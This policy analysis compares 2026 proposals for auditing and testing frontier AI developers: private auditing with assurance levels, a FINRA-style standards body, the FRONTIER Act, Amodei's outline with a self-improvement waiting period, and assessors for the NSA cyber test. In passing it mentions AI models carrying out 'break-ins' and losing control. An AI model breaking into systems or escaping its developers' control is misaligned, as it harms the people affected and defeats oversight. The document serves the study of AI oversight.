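A common set of tests would need someone to run it and some way to make every developer take part. Researchers, executives and legislators proposed several ways to do this in 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues set out a system of private auditing. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body funded by the industry. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a plan to add independent assessors to the government's classified cyber test. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law.

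| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who pays | What the checker may see | Can it block a release? | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditing | A nonprofit overseer of auditors, with government approval of its standards | Unsettled; the researchers want alternatives to payment by the audited company | Internal records, models and staff, in more depth at higher levels | No | Companies that decline, unless a customer, insurer or government insists |
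| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself, under federal oversight | AI companies | New models, 30 days before launch | Not at first, but it could coordinate a slowdown | At first, companies that do not join |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | The developer | Unredacted records, systems and staff | The commerce secretary can, in an emergency | Smaller developers escape most duties |
| Amodei's outline | Congress and a federal agency | Not among its five principles | Whatever an employee could see | Yes | Developers of less powerful models |
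| Assessors for the cyber test | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | The government | Models that developers volunteer | No | Companies that do not volunteer |

### Private auditors and four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside uses it. The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, they would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

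A company with a weak framework could pass a compliance audit like Illinois's, but it would do worse if the auditor also compared it with industry practice.

An audit proves less when the auditor has to take more on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table applies them to an imaginary company's claim that it monitors all internal use of its newest model. The examples of evidence are illustrative and not part of their proposal.

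| Level | What the auditor relies on | Evidence for the monitoring claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mostly about a particular system | The company's description of its monitor, and a test of it | The peak of current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a view of risks across the company | Records of what the monitor caught and missed; interviews with the staff who run it | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
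| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | The auditor's own search of the company's computers for unmonitored use | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Proof that the records are complete and that nobody has altered them | Not yet feasible |

Even bringing every frontier developer up to AAL-1 would be a large change, since most of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had no listed outside tester for weapons or cyber risks. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had some of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but it examined only the speed of the company's research.

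AAL-4 is so hard because an auditor can confirm that a record exists by reading it, but has to search everywhere to show that nothing is missing. When Anthropic searched its own files, it missed one of the four break-ins by its models, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

The most familiar objection to private auditing is that auditors who depend on a company's fees have a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient one. People moving between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies, would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

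These rules would make it harder for a company to buy a favourable report, but the auditor would still want to keep its client. Brundage and colleagues say that people should "urgently" explore other ways of paying auditors, which suggests that they have not solved this problem. Some of them work at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to do the audits. The proposal therefore deserves close scrutiny, though a good one would be difficult to write without people who have tested frontier models.

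There are also too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered accreditation, partnerships between specialist firms and automation of routine checks. These measures take time, but the Accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors by the end of December. If accreditation comes later, the first auditors will have set many of the profession's habits before anyone has checked their competence.

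Audits would be voluntary under this plan. The researchers hope that governments will require them from companies that sell to them, and that insurers will want them too. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has good reason to question a developer closely, but the damage from a catastrophe might exceed the policy limit, which is the most the insurer would have to pay.

### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

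Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator. Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute.

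Under Hassabis's plan, companies would share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body would also create the benchmarks for measuring risk. It would test both what a model can do and whether people can get around its safeguards.

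A shared testing body is attractive mainly because it would test every participating company's models, so a score of 60% could mean the same thing for Google as for OpenAI. Shared funding also helps the body stay independent. If six companies each paid a sixth of the budget, one that left in anger would take 17% of it, whereas a company that drops its own auditor takes away the whole fee. Shared funding would not help if all six companies wanted the same easy test.

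FINRA is powerful largely because American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. The body Hassabis proposes would be voluntary at first, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Until the government made membership compulsory, a company that expected a bad result could stay out, leaving the body with little information about the developers it most needed to examine.

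A more basic objection is that the industry would be checking itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether AI companies should be allowed to do that at all, since their competition for customers and investment is a large part of the problem. Hassabis's answer is federal oversight. How well that answers the objection depends on details such as who appoints the board and whether officials can overrule it. A federal regulator that could rewrite the tests would be a real check, unlike one that only received an annual report.

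Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he had briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other AI companies. He said he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Three days after he published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the FINRA model, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal.

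In mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Elon Musk suggested that rivals test each other's models instead, which would resemble the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Two weeks later, the three companies signed the Accord with the White House. The Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, so it lacks the main advantage of Hassabis's plan.

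Even if a single body tested every developer's models, a failed test would still need to lead to action. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed tests to the right people, and a duty to fix the faults.

### The FRONTIER Act

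The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create such a duty, at least for the biggest companies. It sorts developers into three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
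| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | A published framework that meets federal minimum requirements; a yearly compliance audit; summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

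The yearly audit is almost the same as Illinois's, but the verifier's job is new. A verifier would have to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, including for models that only its staff use. For example, a verifier would have to decide whether the Anthropic staff survey that METR criticised supported the company's conclusion.

Verifiers would send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not tone it down first. The company would then have two weeks to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another week to say whether the plan was enough. The public would get a redacted copy. If officials thought the company had removed too much, they could ask the department to review the redactions, which is a stronger protection than METR's right to complain about them.

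#### Benefits against risks

The bill's definition of "good enough" is its weakest point. A company's precautions pass if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects $50 billion of benefits from a model that could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the developer could argue that the model passes easily. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody knows how to estimate such chances to within a factor of 100, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. The people who bear the risk may also get few of the benefits.

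#### Emergency orders

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The secretary would have to give the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a quick hearing. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

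This is much fairer than the sudden order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter gave a different reason, the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future secretary could probably still use export law to restrict a model for that reason.

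The bill would also close a gap in California's law by counting any loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

#### Burdens, thresholds and verifiers

Rules like these can hurt smaller companies more than large ones because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose a verifier costs $20 million a year. That is 0.6% of yearly AI spending for a company that barely reaches the top tier, but 6% for one that barely counts as large. To address this, the sponsors use tiers that would require only the richest companies to hire a verifier. They have also changed the thresholds since a June draft, which applied its main duties, including hiring a verifier, to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

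This answers the complaint about small companies fairly well, but a small company can build a dangerous model. A start-up that had raised billions but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. The commerce secretary could still suspend its model, but would have no auditor or verifier to warn of a problem. The department could raise the thresholds but never lower them, even though dangerous models may eventually need fewer than 10^26 operations as developers get more ability from the same amount of computing.

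The shortage of qualified people could also delay the most important part of the law, the duty to hire a verifier. That duty begins a year after the department licenses the first verifier with capacity to take on a client, so it would never begin if no qualified verifier applied. Proponents can point out that a verifier may subcontract to specialists, and that congressional auditors would report on the market every year.

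Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity should attract more verifiers, because a small firm could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar claim. But a verifier that was merely careless would have little to fear from the courts. The bill relies heavily on the threat that a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

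#### State laws and the bill's prospects

In return for these duties, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on frontier developers. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters defends the bill as a uniform standard in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". That is reasonable if the federal system works, but if the department were slow to license verifiers, states might already have lost the power to require similar verification.

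OpenAI supports the bill, according to a Politico report that Rubio-Licht cites. Fathom, a group that helped develop the idea of independent verifiers, endorsed the sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom argues that the dispute over Fable 5 showed the need for a neutral way to settle whether a product is too dangerous to sell.

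The bill has made little progress despite support from a leading developer. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two other AI safety bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as far from agreement and President Trump as opposed to regulation. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

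### Amodei's outline

In June, Anthropic proposed binding rules, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue and increased for repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). By July, according to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a counterpart to the Federal Aviation Administration with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must also slow down so that work on preventing risks can catch up.

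In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns this into five principles for a law. He wants developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. He also wants a slower pace for frontier AI as a whole and a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The government could also block training that it considered too risky.

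Amodei's waiting period is the most original proposal because it addresses how little time there may be to test each model, while the others mostly address whether one model is safe. If each model helped build its successor within a month, a verifier who reported every six months would be several models behind. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for tests, but someone would have to decide what counts as a "much stronger" model before those tests had finished.

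The plan is still an outline, not a bill, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for a company getting the government to adopt rules that suit the company.

Anthropic has a good deal to gain. Karpf points out that it is leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Rules that slow every developer down could also help the leader stay ahead.

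Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of capture before. His better defence is that he has not asked for two protections that a company trying to capture its regulator would probably want. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A waiting period would also first affect the developer with the strongest model, which at the moment may well be Anthropic.

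Sacks has therefore identified a conflict of interest. It is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the rules' details, but it does not show that the rules would be bad. If officials chose the threshold for a "much stronger" model and tested it on several companies' models, Anthropic would find it harder to get a threshold that suited its own release schedule.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that brought every company up to Anthropic's level would still leave a great deal of danger.

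### Independent assessors for the government's cyber test

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a much smaller proposal about the classified cyber test that Trump ordered in June. The proposal could probably go ahead without Congress. The director of the NSA helps set the test's standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

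The Defense Department would bring in research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings, suitable staff and experience working with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use.

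The Federation also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get a new model before the public does. No such criteria exist now, so a company the government turns down cannot tell whether it failed a security test or lacked the right connections.

Adding an assessor takes time, and the government has at most 30 days with a model. The Federation acknowledges the delay but considers it manageable because the centres already have contracts. Independence is a more serious problem. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already employs them on other work, so they would be independent of the developers but not of the government. A second team could still find a technical error, but it might hesitate to report that its sponsor had favoured one company over another.

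The assessors would also inherit the limits of the test itself, which is voluntary and covers only cyberattacks.

### Developers outside the United States

Any country could adopt private auditing, but the other proposals depend on American institutions. A common objection is that rules binding only American companies may slow them down while Chinese competitors carry on. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants to keep limits on exports of advanced chips while working with China on safety, and he has welcomed a hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents.

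Hassabis wants his proposed testing body to cover foreign and American models, both open and closed, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. Musk's idea of mutual testing included "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Neither plan explains why a company such as DeepSeek would hand an unreleased model to an American organisation or to its rivals. Rubio-Licht expects difficulty getting Chinese developers to cooperate.

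The FRONTIER Act relies on compulsion and applies to any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese developer with American customers. The United States could threaten to shut it out of the American market, as the EU can do in its own market under the AI Act. That threat might work on a company that sells access to a model on its own servers, but it would be much weaker against one that had already let people download its model. American officials would also have no practical way to inspect records in China without the Chinese government's help.

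An American body could still test a foreign open-weight model as soon as it came out, without anyone's permission. The test would come too late to stop the release, but hospitals and power companies would quickly learn what an attacker could do with the model.
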